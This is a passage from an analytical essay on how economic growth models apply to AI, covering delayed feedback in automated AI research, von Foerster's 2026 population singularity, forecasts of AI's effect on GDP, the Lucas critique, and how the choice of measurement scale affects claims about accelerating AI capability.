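The delay turns a Type II explosion into a Type I explosion, but it does not restore steady growth. In the last section's example, software became infinite after 16.65 months. With a three-month delay, and no progress in the three months before the start, it would have reached only about 10 times its starting level by then. But its level, measured relative to the start, would eventually square about every 6.4 months. A thousandfold improvement would become about a millionfold improvement 6.4 months later, and about a trillionfold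 improvement 6.4 months after that.

In Solomonoff's example with the three-month minimum, extra research labour is useless during the wait because each round produces one doubling regardless of how much labour is available, whereas in Li and colleagues' model it finds more improvements in the same three months. Real research is probably somewhere in between. A larger workforce could test more ideas while a model trains, but some of those ideas would depend on the results of the training.

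The theorem also applies only to systems where all feedback is delayed. If some improvements help immediately, such as a better coding tool that researchers can use the same day, they form a second loop without a delay. The equations would again have a singularity if this loop alone were strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Ord's argument that the fastest loops soon run out of improvements is a reason to doubt that the loop would be this strong, but it doesn't rule it out.

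### Two steady phases with an acceleration between them

With a three-month minimum, Solomonoff's example has two long periods of steady growth. Computing speed doubles every two years until year 2 and every three months from year 3.5. A balanced-growth model could describe either period with the right value of g, but neither value would describe the year and a half between the two periods.

Extrapolating from any one period gives very wrong speeds for the others. The old trend predicts a speed of 8 in year 6, when the actual speed is 8,192. An explosive curve fitted to the acceleration predicts infinite speed in year 4, when the actual speed is 32. Projecting the new trend backwards gives a speed in year 0 about 2,000 times too low.

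In the Solow–Swan model, an economy disturbed by a war or a rise in saving returns to the same long-run growth rate. In Solomonoff's example, growth leaves its old rate permanently because researchers have become faster. The model's account of adjustment therefore doesn't apply, and convergence rates estimated from postwar recoveries can't be used to predict how long such a change would take.

GDP could follow a path of the same shape, but much more slowly. Growth rises from 2 to 19 percent in Jones and Tonetti's private-business case, and from 3 to 27 percent in the economy limited by land, but both transitions take more than a century. These economies have to save for their machines, and in Jones and Tonetti's model they also have to automate one difficult task after another. Software that improves while running on existing chips needs much less saving and automation. AI capability could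 therefore be well into its second steady phase while GDP growth still looked normal.

The second phase would also have to end eventually. Ord lists possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips and of available training data, and notes that progress could stop well below the highest physically possible intelligence.

An observer can learn very little about the second phase from the first. In Solomonoff's example, the three-month minimum determines the final growth rate, but it has no effect on the data until year 3.75, because every earlier round takes at least that long. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's private-business case, the share of tasks that people will always have to do makes no visible difference to growth for 75 years.

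## How have growth models been used to forecast the long run?

Forecasters have extrapolated past growth in three ways. Some continue the steady growth of the last 150 years, assuming that the growth regime won't change. Others fit a single accelerating curve to thousands of years of data, assuming that one law covers the whole period. A third group divides history into phases of steady growth and expects another phase to follow. The resulting forecasts range from growth of 2 percent a year to infinite growth.

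### Extending 150 years of steady growth

American income per person has grown at 2 percent a year for 150 years, rising almost 20-fold. Another 74 years at that rate would make Americans a little over four times as rich by 2100 as they are today. Conversable Economist uses this record to argue that AI will have only a modest effect on growth for a decade or two. To support this, it quotes Jones's point that many past inventions, such as better scientific instruments, also automated part of the work of research, yet the long-run growth rate didn't change.

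Even so, 150 years is a short record. If steady growth had the same 2 percent chance of breaking down every year, it would last 150 years only about 5 percent of the time, so the true chance is probably lower. But a yearly chance of 2 percent adds up to about 40 percent over 25 years, so the record can't rule out even a fairly likely break.

The calculation also assumes that each of the 150 years was a fair test of whether growth would break from its trend. If the break would come from machines that can do all of a researcher's work, none of those years was a test, because no such machines existed. Partial automation did happen many times in those years, and growth stayed near 2 percent. The record is therefore weak evidence about AI that replaces researchers, though it is good evidence about AI that helps them.

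Steady growth may also have depended on population growth, which is now slowing. In the semi-endogenous model, technology improves at a constant rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. If population growth ends and nothing replaces it as a source of new researchers, the model predicts that economic growth will fall below 2 percent. Anyone who extends the 2 percent trend to 2100 is therefore also forecasting the supply of researchers, human or artificial.

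### The curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

Growth has not been steady over longer periods. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) contrasts 150 years of constant growth in income per person in the leading economies with 10,000 years of accelerating growth in world output.

Michael Kremer, the economist behind the O-ring theory, modelled population and technology together in 1993. Models of this kind describe a loop. Before industrialisation, more food supported more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. In the simplest version, the population N is always as large as technology allows, and each person adds equally to the growth rate of technology. Population growth is then proportional to population:

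dN/dt = cN²

The solution is N = 1/(c(t* − t)), which becomes infinite at date t*. Each doubling takes half the time remaining until t*.

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had fitted almost the same curve in 1960. They reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population should cope better with nature and grow faster. They used 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found

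N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical error of about 7 percent. They gave the date of infinite population as Friday, 13 November 2026. In Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way.

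The table shows what the formula gives for the start of each year.

| Year | Population in the formula | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 1.5% |
| 1993 | 5.5 billion | 2.9% |
| 2016 | 17 billion | 9% |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 53% |

The actual world population was about 3 billion in 1960 and is a little over 8 billion now. The formula reaches that level in 2003.

But the formula worked well for about three decades after its publication. In 1987 Umpleby published the article *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. A historian whom Gibbs interviewed says the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993.

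The growth regime had changed long before then. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper came out, and that the birth rate today is roughly half its 1960 level. The formula required growth to keep rising, but its totals stayed accurate because the population had risen above the formula's curve and took decades to fall below it. Anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the formula was confirmed for a quarter of a century after its central assumption failed.

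The link between output and population stopped holding. According to Cohen, von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. As countries grew richer, output went into higher incomes instead of larger families. No shortage of food or space stopped the acceleration, and 2,000 years of population totals could not have revealed the shift to smaller families in advance.

The margin of five and a half years measured only how precisely the data fixed the date if the formula was right, and didn't account for the chance that the formula would stop being right. Even the latest date within the margin, in 2032, would imply about 33 billion people today if the other constants stayed the same.

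Li and colleagues point out that this kind of growth has returned as a hypothesis about software. Their equation for fully automated AI research has the same form as von Foerster's, but with weaker feedback. The growth rate is proportional to software quality to the power of 0.39, whereas in von Foerster's equation it is proportional to population to the power of 1.01. Von Foerster's equation has no variable for people's decisions to have fewer children, and the software equation has none for a possible decision by a company or government to run fewer AI researchers.

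### One theory for steady growth and acceleration

Davidson argues that one theory can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth after it. For most of history, people, capital and technology all increased when output did, so growth accelerated. After the demographic transition, in which birth rates fell as incomes rose, more output no longer produced more people. Economic growth then depended on a population that grew independently of output, and stopped accelerating.

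This theory also suggests why the acceleration might resume. In Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu, a researcher at Epoch AI, says that AI could restore the broken link between output and ideas. Farming economies once used extra output to feed more people, who came up with more ideas. An economy with AI could spend extra output on chips and run more AI workers on them to get more ideas.

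That is a better basis for a forecast than a fitted curve, because it identifies what stopped the acceleration and what could restart it. But economists already knew about both periods when they developed the theory, so its success in explaining them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The data on the distant past are also poor. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, find the theory persuasive but give some weight to rival explanations, in which institutions matter more than the number of people having ideas.

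### Growth as a series of phases

*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), by Robin Hanson, whose model of machine intelligence appeared in section three, describes growth as a series of phases, each with its own constant growth rate, rather than as one accelerating curve. David Roodman returns to the idea in *Revisiting Hanson's "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes"*.

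The phase method allows for regime changes without explaining them. Besiroglu estimates that the Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate roughly tenfold. If another transition had the same effect, growth would rise from 3 percent a year to 30 percent, and the world economy would double in less than three years instead of 23.

But there are few transitions to learn from, only two if the phases are foraging, farming and industry. Only farming has a clear beginning and end, since the length of the foraging phase depends on when the count begins and the industrial phase isn't over.

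If we generously count both earlier phases as complete, and assume that phase lengths vary as randomly as the waits between rare accidents, a 90 percent confidence interval for the average length runs from 0.4 to 5.6 times the average of the two. That is a 13-fold range, whereas twenty phases would give a range of about twofold. The size of the next increase in growth would be just as hard to estimate, because there have been only two earlier increases.

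Even the number of growth phases is uncertain. Besiroglu calls it an open question whether the Industrial Revolution began a new phase or continued an older acceleration. If it began a new phase, today's steady growth is normal and will last until something ends it, but if it continued an acceleration, the steady growth since then is the exception. Both descriptions fit much of the same data, but they lead to different forecasts if nothing new is invented.

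### From 0.07 to 30 percent a year

Most recent forecasts of AI's effect on growth start from assumptions about what AI can do and calculate the effect on output, rather than extending a historical trend. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen of these forecasts. The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu and the highest from *GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI. Between them are forecasts from the Penn Wharton Budget Model; the OECD; Goldman Sachs; Korinek and Suh; and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

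The table shows the extra growth each forecast attributes to AI, except in the last two rows, which show total growth. The third column gives output after ten years as a multiple of initial output, assuming the rate holds throughout and the economy otherwise grows by 2 percent a year. Without AI, the multiple would be 1.22.

| Forecast | Growth per year | Output after ten years | Main assumption |
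|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | +0.07 points | 1.23 | AI profitably takes over 4.6% of tasks |
| Penn Wharton | +0.15 points | 1.24 | Firms eventually automate only 23% of the tasks AI could affect |
| OECD, high-exposure countries | +0.4 to 1.3 points | 1.27 to 1.38 | The result depends on how widely firms adopt AI |
| Goldman Sachs | +1.5 points | 1.41 | AI could replace up to a quarter of current work |
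| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | +2.8 points | 1.60 | Office work becomes 30% more productive and innovation speeds up permanently |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% in total | 5.2 | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| *GATE* | 30% in total by 2035 | 13.8 | More computing power automates most tasks, and investment is enormous |

The forecasts differ hugely, though the comparison is rough because some are for productivity and others for output, and they cover different countries. Acemoglu's forecast and the one by Korinek and Suh differ about 250-fold when both are given as yearly figures. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap at 25-fold because it compares Acemoglu's total for ten years with Korinek and Suh's rate for one year.

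Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that will use AI by the cost saving on those tasks. He estimates that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. On these tasks, AI saves 27 percent of labour costs. Since labour is only part of their cost, the total saving is 0.71 percent of output over the decade.

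No plausible change to the first two numbers would produce an acceleration. Even if AI took over every task in the economy with the same saving, productivity would rise only once, by about 15 percent, or 1.4 percent a year if spread over ten years. The method adds up cost savings on the work people do now and leaves out the two loops that drive explosive growth in other models, in which output is invested in more artificial workers and those workers speed up research. Leaving them out may be reasonable for the next few years, but it means the low forecast is not evidence against them.

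The high forecasts contain equally strong assumptions. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent forecast assumes full automation on a fixed schedule. *GATE* derives the pace of automation from the growth of computing power, but it also assumes a planner who invests whatever would be best for people over their lifetimes. That planner would have invested about 25 trillion dollars in 2025, far more than anyone actually invested. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, doesn't personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

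In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap between forecasts mainly to whether forecasters assume artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. They add that the low forecasts consider only the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4. For someone who expects AI to keep improving, those forecasts are therefore estimates of what firms could gain from existing technology.

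But economists also disagree about what more capable AI would do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey in which economists gave a 14 percent chance to an exceptionally rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, the study's experts forecast growth of only around 4 percent a year. They may expect weak links to remain, since AI could surpass people at many tasks without replacing them in every task.

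A modest forecast for the next decade is also compatible with an explosion later. In Jones and Tonetti's private-business case, the small gain by 2060 amounts to less than half a percentage point of extra growth a year, close to the OECD's lower figure. Yet one version of that case ends in an explosion.

### Arguments for and against explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30 percent above its previous maximum, so a rapid recovery from a disaster doesn't count. An economy growing at a constant 30 percent a year would qualify, even though it would be on a balanced growth path in the sense of section one. Part of their case therefore requires only a much faster steady rate, not acceleration without limit.

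Their strongest argument combines research with full automation. Section four gave a condition for an explosion when machines do some of the tasks in production and research. If machines do all the research and technology multiplies the whole production function, that condition becomes simpler. With r as the return to research and *a* as capital's exponent in production, growth explodes if

r + a > 1

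Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for r for the American economy as a whole, so *a* only has to exceed 0.68. If twice as many machines could produce twice as much, *a* would be 1. If land received 5 percent of income, as in the last section's example, *a* would still be 0.95, well above 0.68. Growth in that example settled at 27 percent only because technology improved at a fixed rate. Once richer economies can buy faster research, a 5 percent share for land no longer prevents an explosion.

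The condition is therefore much easier to meet than the one for software alone, which needs r to exceed 1. In *Hear This Idea*, Besiroglu describes an estimate for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose volunteers record every proposed improvement and test it in games. The estimated return to research was slightly below 1. At that value, growth from software alone would fade, but adding capital would more than meet the condition. The argument still assumes that machines replace workers in nearly every task and that no scarce input limits growth.

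Another of their arguments does not depend on technological progress after full automation. It uses an AK economy that can build artificial workers. They estimate that the human brain performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, which would cost 15,000 dollars on current hardware. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, an economy that invested 20 percent of its output would grow by 30 percent a year. Delays of a few years in building the machines would lower this rate only slightly.

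The weak point is the price of an artificial worker. In their model, if one cost ten times as much, growth would fall from about 30 percent a year to 6 percent. The calculation also assumes little depreciation. If chips and other capital lost 15 percent of their value each year, growth of 30 percent would fall to 15 percent. Since nobody knows how much computing a machine needs to match a worker, this argument shows that very fast steady growth is possible, not that it is likely.

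They also argue that fast automation could cause a temporary surge. In the last section's two-task economy, making half of the work free quadrupled output once the displaced workers had moved to the other half. If that happened over five years, growth would average 32 percent a year. Spread over fifty years, the same change would add less than 3 percent a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to the idea that AI will cause explosive growth, and they take regulation especially seriously. Governments could slow AI enough to prevent explosive growth, but this would generally require lasting global cooperation. Training AI is also getting cheaper, so governments would have to control more people.

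They find appeals to physical limits less convincing, because critics rarely say how much growth a limit would allow. Even the 20-fold ceiling in the last section's scarce-land example would allow 11 years of growth at 30 percent a year.

People might also insist that other people do certain jobs, such as teaching or judging. Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection may underestimate AI that could flexibly replace people across many tasks. But greater ability won't make AI a substitute if customers specifically want to deal with a person. Such jobs could be permanent weak links, like the 3 percent of tasks that eventually ended the acceleration in Jones and Tonetti's simulation.

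In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They advise against much confidence in this estimate because it relies on economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. In a later article, *AI and explosive growth redux*, their organisation, Epoch AI, again argues that explosive growth is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, but finds large accelerations more plausible than before because it now considers bottlenecks overrated. Both men also worked on *GATE*, so the review, the model and the article are closely related, not independent, opinions.

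## Which "what if" questions can these models answer?

Someone who asks "What if AI research were fully automated in 2028?" could be asking a logical question, about what follows from a given set of equations and parameters, or a conditional one, about what would happen next in the actual world, starting from where we now stand. Forecasters need an answer to the conditional question, but a growth model directly provides an answer only to the logical one, and that answer can be correct while being a bad answer to the conditional question.

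### One event, two questions

The revised review by Trammell and Korinek contains a simple answer to the logical question. It uses the semi-endogenous model, in which human researchers improve technology at λ/β times the rate of population growth, n, in the long run. If machines do the research instead, better technology pays for more research, and the long-run rate becomes

growth of A = λn/(β − λ)

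provided that β is larger than λ. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that λ/β is about one third. With that value, automation raises the long-run growth of technology from one third to one half of population growth. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology growth rises from 0.33 to 0.5 percent.

The model has only one kind of research, so this answer assumes that the automated AI researchers can also do all other research, while people still produce the goods.

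The derivation is valid, but one can object that a forecaster can learn almost nothing from it about the years after 2028. The answer would be the same for 1928 or 2128. Neither rate is close to the present one, since technology in rich countries has long improved by about 2 percent a year. The share of people who work in research has been rising, which keeps growth above the formula's rate for as long as the share can rise. The actual economy is therefore on neither of the two paths that the formula compares.

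A comparison of two balanced paths leaves out four things a forecaster would need to know: how many chips and researchers the world had in 2028, what happened between the old path and the new one, which parameters kept their values once machines took over, and how likely the takeover was.

The economist Joan Robinson made a similar argument about growth theory long before anyone applied it to AI. Harris (2004) recounts in *Joan Robinson on “History versus Equilibrium”* that she thought the real trouble with the theory of capital was that economists confused "comparisons of equilibrium positions" with the history of how an economy accumulates capital. Comparing two economies in equilibrium, one with more capital than the other, doesn't show how the one with less could come to have as much. She thought a model of actual history had to be able to leave equilibrium, and should normally be out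 of it. Harris treats the Solow–Swan model as a special case of the theory she was criticising.

### The path after 2028

Robinson's argument has less force against economists who calculate the whole path. Trammell and Korinek expect automating research to cause temporary rapid growth as capital pours into the research sector. They estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The total computing power of Nvidia chips in use has doubled roughly every ten months for six years.

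For example, suppose the doubling continues, and from the start of 2028 a tenth of the chips are used for research alongside people. The boom ends in 2033, after which the chips used for research grow only as fast as output. The population grows by 1 percent a year. Before 2028, technology improves by 2 percent a year because the number of human researchers grows by 6 percent a year. The table shows the yearly growth of technology for two pairs of exponents, both with a ratio of one third.

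| Date | λ = 1, β = 3 | λ = 0.5, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Just before automation | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Just after automation | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| 2030 | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| 2033 | 19% | 8.4% |
| 2043 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 2058 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 2083 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Long run | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The last row shows the result of comparing balanced paths. It leaves out nearly everything that would matter to people alive in 2028, including a few years of extraordinary growth and several decades of decline.

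Growth models can also compare paths that aren't balanced, so the objection is wrong if it means they can't. But the path in the table depends on the number of chips, the share of them used for research and the year the boom ends, and none of these comes from growth theory. If the boom lasted until 2036 instead, the peak would be higher and later, but the long run would be the same.

Trammell and Korinek point out that the estimate by Bloom and colleagues gives the ratio of λ to β but not whether both are high or both are low. This difference between the two columns doesn't affect the long-run growth rate, but it changes the growth rate in 2033 by more than a factor of two.

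### Parameters that the event would change

The table keeps λ and β constant through the takeover. Lucas criticised a similar practice in macroeconomics in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists estimated their models' parameters from past behaviour and then used the models to simulate new policies. But many of those parameters summarise people's decisions, which depend on their expectations. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore the parameters.

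One of his examples is inflation. Firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general rise for higher demand for its own product. Suppose output rises by half a percent for each point of unexpected inflation, and people expect inflation of 2 percent. In the data, years with 5 percent inflation will have 1.5 percent more output than years with 2 percent. A government that relied on this pattern and kept inflation at 5 percent would get the extra output only until people came to expect 5 percent.

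In the 2028 case, this argument applies most clearly to saving. The Solow–Swan model fixes the saving rate, but full automation of research could raise the return on capital and change what people expect to earn. Trammell and Korinek note that a higher interest rate could make people save more or less. Automation could also shift income from wage earners to owners of capital, who currently save a larger share of their income.

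Research budgets could change as well. A company profits from an innovation only until a competitor comes up with a better one. If automation makes innovations arrive faster, each one earns money for a shorter time, and companies have less reason to pay for research. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which this effect prevents automated research from raising growth. They also describe one by Aghion and colleagues in which partly automating research lowers growth.

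Lucas argued that economists have some chance of predicting how people will respond to a change in the rules if people fully understand it, but much less chance if the change is unannounced or unfamiliar. He doubted that anyone could work out how companies had interpreted the 1962 American tax credit for investment, because the policy was new. Full automation of research would be far less familiar than a tax credit. Investors who saw it coming might build data centres in 2027, so the starting point in 2028 would already depend on their expectations.

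His critique is mainly about decisions. In a footnote, he accepted that technological change could shift the parameters of production for other reasons. That also applies here, because Trammell and Korinek give technical reasons why λ and β themselves might change when machines take over research:

- Human brains exchange information slowly, but additional chips can become part of one larger, well-connected system. Research labour might then have a higher λ.
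- Ideas may get harder to find partly because people can consider only small combinations of existing ideas. A large AI model might consider bigger ones, which would lower β.
- As research has expanded, the average ability of researchers may have fallen. A company could instead run many copies of its best AI researcher. One estimate that removes the effect of falling ability puts λ/β at 3/5.

If the takeover raised the ratio from 1/3 to 3/5, long-run technology growth in the example would rise from 0.33 to 1.5 percent, three times the earlier answer of 0.5 percent. Growth might rise less than this, because research may need information that only ordinary economic activity produces. If so, millions of virtual researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce it.

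Calibrated simulations, which choose their parameters to match present data, deal with the starting point but not with this problem. Trammell and Korinek show why in the case of wages after machines have taken over production as well. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is now one half. One can write today's production function in either of these ways:

Y = 1/(1/(AK) + 1/(BL))

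Y = 1/(1/(AK) + 2/(2BL))

They are the same equation, so no data about today's economy could favour one over the other. Now suppose full automation makes capital and labour perfect substitutes. If the weight of 2 in the second version stays in place, the two become

Y = AK + BL

Y = AK + 2 × 2BL

The wage is B in the first and 4B in the second. A weight of one half instead of 2 would give B/4. The three calibrations fit the present equally well, but the highest wage is 16 times the lowest. An economist who picks one is making an assumption about what automation leaves unchanged.

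### How likely is the event, and what would it reveal?

You can work out what would follow from an event without knowing its probability, but you need the probability to use the answer in a forecast. If machines had a 10 percent chance of taking over AI research in 2028, and this would cause an explosion half the time, the scenario would contribute 5 percentage points to the probability of an explosion.

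In the first version of their review, Trammell and Korinek recall that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that AI would soon replace all human labour. An economist at the time could have correctly worked out what this would do to growth and wages, but the answer would have been useless as a forecast for the 1970s.

A less obvious problem is that modellers who insert automation from outside the model leave everything else as it was. In reality, full automation in 2028 would have causes that would also affect what came next. It would be more likely if AI research were easy to speed up, money were plentiful and governments did not intervene.

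For example, suppose the returns to research in AI software are equally likely to be above or below 1, the threshold for an explosion in the simplest model. Suppose the probability that machines take over the research by 2028 is 30 percent if returns are high and 10 percent if they are low. If the takeover happens, the probability of high returns rises from 50 percent to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75 percent. A simulation that inserts the takeover but keeps the 50 percent probability of high returns would underestimate the probability of an explosion.

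In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman reports an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the Lucas critique also applies to the method Lucas recommended, and he proposes to model policy as a choice. For the 2028 case, this would mean modelling why companies decide to automate research and why governments let them. Most models in the AI debate take these decisions as given.

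### What the modellers claim

The people who build these models mostly don't present them as forecasts. In the first version of their review, Trammell and Korinek say they focus on the long run rather than on transitions, and that they are surveying possibilities "instead of attempting to predict the future". In the revised version, they ask under what conditions AI would end constant growth, which is a question about what follows from given assumptions. It is unfair to criticise them for failing to predict what will happen, since they didn't set out to do that.

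In the conclusion of the revised version, however, Trammell and Korinek go further and call their scenarios "plausible trajectories that could materialize within decades or even years". This is a claim about the actual world. Their equations show what full automation would do but give no reason to expect it within years. For that, they cite the rapid progress of AI systems, a forecasting platform and other researchers' calibrated simulations.

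Li and colleagues call their explosion dates illustrations, and they are also careful about the starting point. They mention OpenAI's report that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. They don't put this figure into the equation for AI research as an estimate of research labour, because it measures how long the agents run, not how much research they accomplish.

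### What a logical answer is good for

A logical answer can show that a forecaster's assumptions contradict each other. Robinson accepted this use of equilibrium. According to Harris, she thought it helped in "eliminating contradictions" and in identifying causes that a historian would have to consider.

The Solow–Swan model itself came out of an exercise of this kind. In his Nobel lecture, Solow describes the earlier growth theory of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which steady growth required

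saving rate = capital-output ratio × growth rate of the labour force

They treated all three numbers as given, so the equation would hold only by luck. Most economies should therefore have suffered long spells of worsening unemployment or labour shortage. Solow remarked that a visitor from Mars who had read this literature would expect to find capitalism in ruins. Since capitalism was not in ruins, one of the assumptions had to be wrong, and he let the capital-output ratio vary.

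The change also refuted the popular idea that a developing country could grow permanently faster just by saving more. If an economy has capital worth three years of output and saves 9 percent of its output after replacing worn-out equipment, it grows by 3 percent a year. If the capital-output ratio were fixed, saving 18 percent would double growth to 6 percent, provided there were enough spare workers. With diminishing returns to capital, the extra growth is temporary. Diminishing returns are therefore incompatible with permanently faster growth from saving alone, and showing this required no data on any actual country.

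The same kind of check works for 2028. Suppose someone expects machines to take over all research while people continue to produce the goods, accepts that λ/β is one third, and predicts that growth will accelerate forever. These beliefs conflict, because the long-run formula implies that the acceleration must end with that ratio. To avoid the contradiction, the forecaster would need evidence either that automated research has higher returns or that the automated researchers will soon learn to automate production too.

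Logical results can also show how much a forecast depends on a special case. Many people hope that full automation will leave workers with a stable share of income. Trammell and Korinek find that this is possible if machines can build more machines without labour, consumer goods still need labour, and the elasticity of substitution in producing those goods is exactly one. At any other elasticity, either labour's share falls towards zero or a lack of labour limits the growth of consumption. Such results are useful even without a date or starting point, and they may well be the most valuable thing growth models offer forecasters.

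### Explosive models have the same problem

Models of explosive growth avoid one part of the objection because they have no final balanced path to distract from the transition. The rest of the objection applies to them too, and they depend even more on the starting point.

In the Solow–Swan base economy, half of any error in the initial capital-output ratio disappears within about 13 years, but in an explosive model, errors grow. In the earlier example of automated AI research, an initial doubling time of 4.5 months would put the explosion in May 2029 if machines took over at the start of 2028. If the initial doubling time were actually 6 months, the explosion would come more than five months later. In month 16, the software would be 4,100 times as good as at the start with the 4.5-month doubling time, but only 26 times as good with the 6-month one.

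Even if the starting point were known perfectly, the date could vary widely. Li and colleagues use a version of the equation in which individual improvements arrive at random times, and they calculate how the date depends on the size of those improvements. The table applies their 90 percent ranges to a takeover at the start of 2028.

| Each improvement makes the software | The explosion comes between |
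|---|---|
| 1% better | April and June 2029 |
| Twice as good | October 2028 and August 2030 |
| Ten times as good | July 2028 and October 2032 |

Nobody has measured the size of a typical improvement, and Li and colleagues say it has no direct counterpart in data. The ranges also don't account for uncertainty about λ, β and the initial doubling time.

The Lucas critique also applies here, because the equation assumes that automated researchers keep working to make AI more capable. A company or government could assign some of them to other work, such as safety research. Li and colleagues show that diverting a constant share only postpones the explosion. If half of the automated workforce did other work, the explosion would come after about 44 months instead of 17. But if the diverted share rose with capability, reaching 47 percent when software was ten times as good as at the start and 85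 percent when it was a thousand times as good, growth would be exponential, with no explosion. With the same λ and β, the model can produce a singularity or steady growth, depending on how people respond to the acceleration.

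## Could measurements of AI show that the regime has changed?

Measurements can show that AI progress has become faster, and they probably already have. It is much harder to identify from them which equation progress now follows, and a forecaster would need that equation to decide whether to predict a new steady phase or an explosion. The first problem is that AI capability has no natural unit, and there are also statistical difficulties.

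### The same progress on different scales

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* illustrates this with chess programs. Their usual measure, the Elo rating, is the logarithm of a more basic one, strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and 400 extra Elo points multiply those odds by ten. A program that gains 400 points every five years therefore becomes ten times as strong every five years.

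| Year | Elo rating | Strength | Chance of beating the original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 2,400 | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 2,800 | 100 | 99% |
| 15 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The same progress in chess programs is linear when measured by Elo rating, exponential when measured by strength, and almost flat when measured by the chance of winning. The claim that chess programs improve "only linearly" therefore reflects the Elo scale as much as the programs.

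A change of scale can even produce a singularity. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 percent of its tasks, and this failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. The system fails once in 10 tasks at the start, once in 20 after five months, once in 50 after eight and once in 100 after nine. After ten months it no longer fails, so the average number of tasks between failures becomes infinite. The curve is a hyperbola, like von Foerster's, but reliability has only risen in a straight line from 90 to 100 percent. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term borrowed from physics, because the infinity comes from the choice of measure.

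Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. METR records how long skilled people need for a set of computer tasks, and the horizon is the task length at which an AI system succeeds 50% of the time. An infinite horizon would mean a system could complete tasks of this kind, however long. The system might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity, since the tasks don't test for either.

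Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. Elo and strength are similar, but reliability and time between failures are not, because reliability cannot exceed 100 percent. If one measure has a singularity, any similar measure has one at the same time. However, growth can be faster than exponential on one measure but not on a similar one. If strength grew as e^(t²), its growth rate would rise forever, while the growth rate of its logarithm, t², would fall.

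A sharp break also remains after a change of scale. If progress becomes twice as fast overnight, its speed doubles on every smooth scale, because changing the scale multiplies the speeds just before and just after the break by the same number. But researchers have to compare averages over months or years, and those comparisons depend on the scale. A quantity that grows by a constant 38 percent a year adds 90 percent more in its second two years than in its first two, even though there is no break.

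### Which abilities are speeding up?

A single number for capability also doesn't show which abilities are improving. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the loop in which AI improves AI.

Algorithms could therefore accelerate while broad capabilities did not. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the flow of further improvements by 1.2 percent, which is enough for algorithms to accelerate, but weakens their effect on broad capabilities by 0.3 percent. Broad capabilities accelerate only if the difference between these two numbers exceeds 1. Here it is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so their growth slows even as algorithms improve faster and faster.

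Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to come first in work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and software. Most AI tests also need answers that are easy to check, so an index built from them could make a narrow acceleration look general. GDP could instead miss a narrow acceleration, because it would hardly change until broad capabilities improved.

A narrow acceleration may also be short. If AI improves only one of two procedures that developers need to train a model, the other soon limits progress. A procedure already at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can also at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. In its first months, a growth spurt would look just like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

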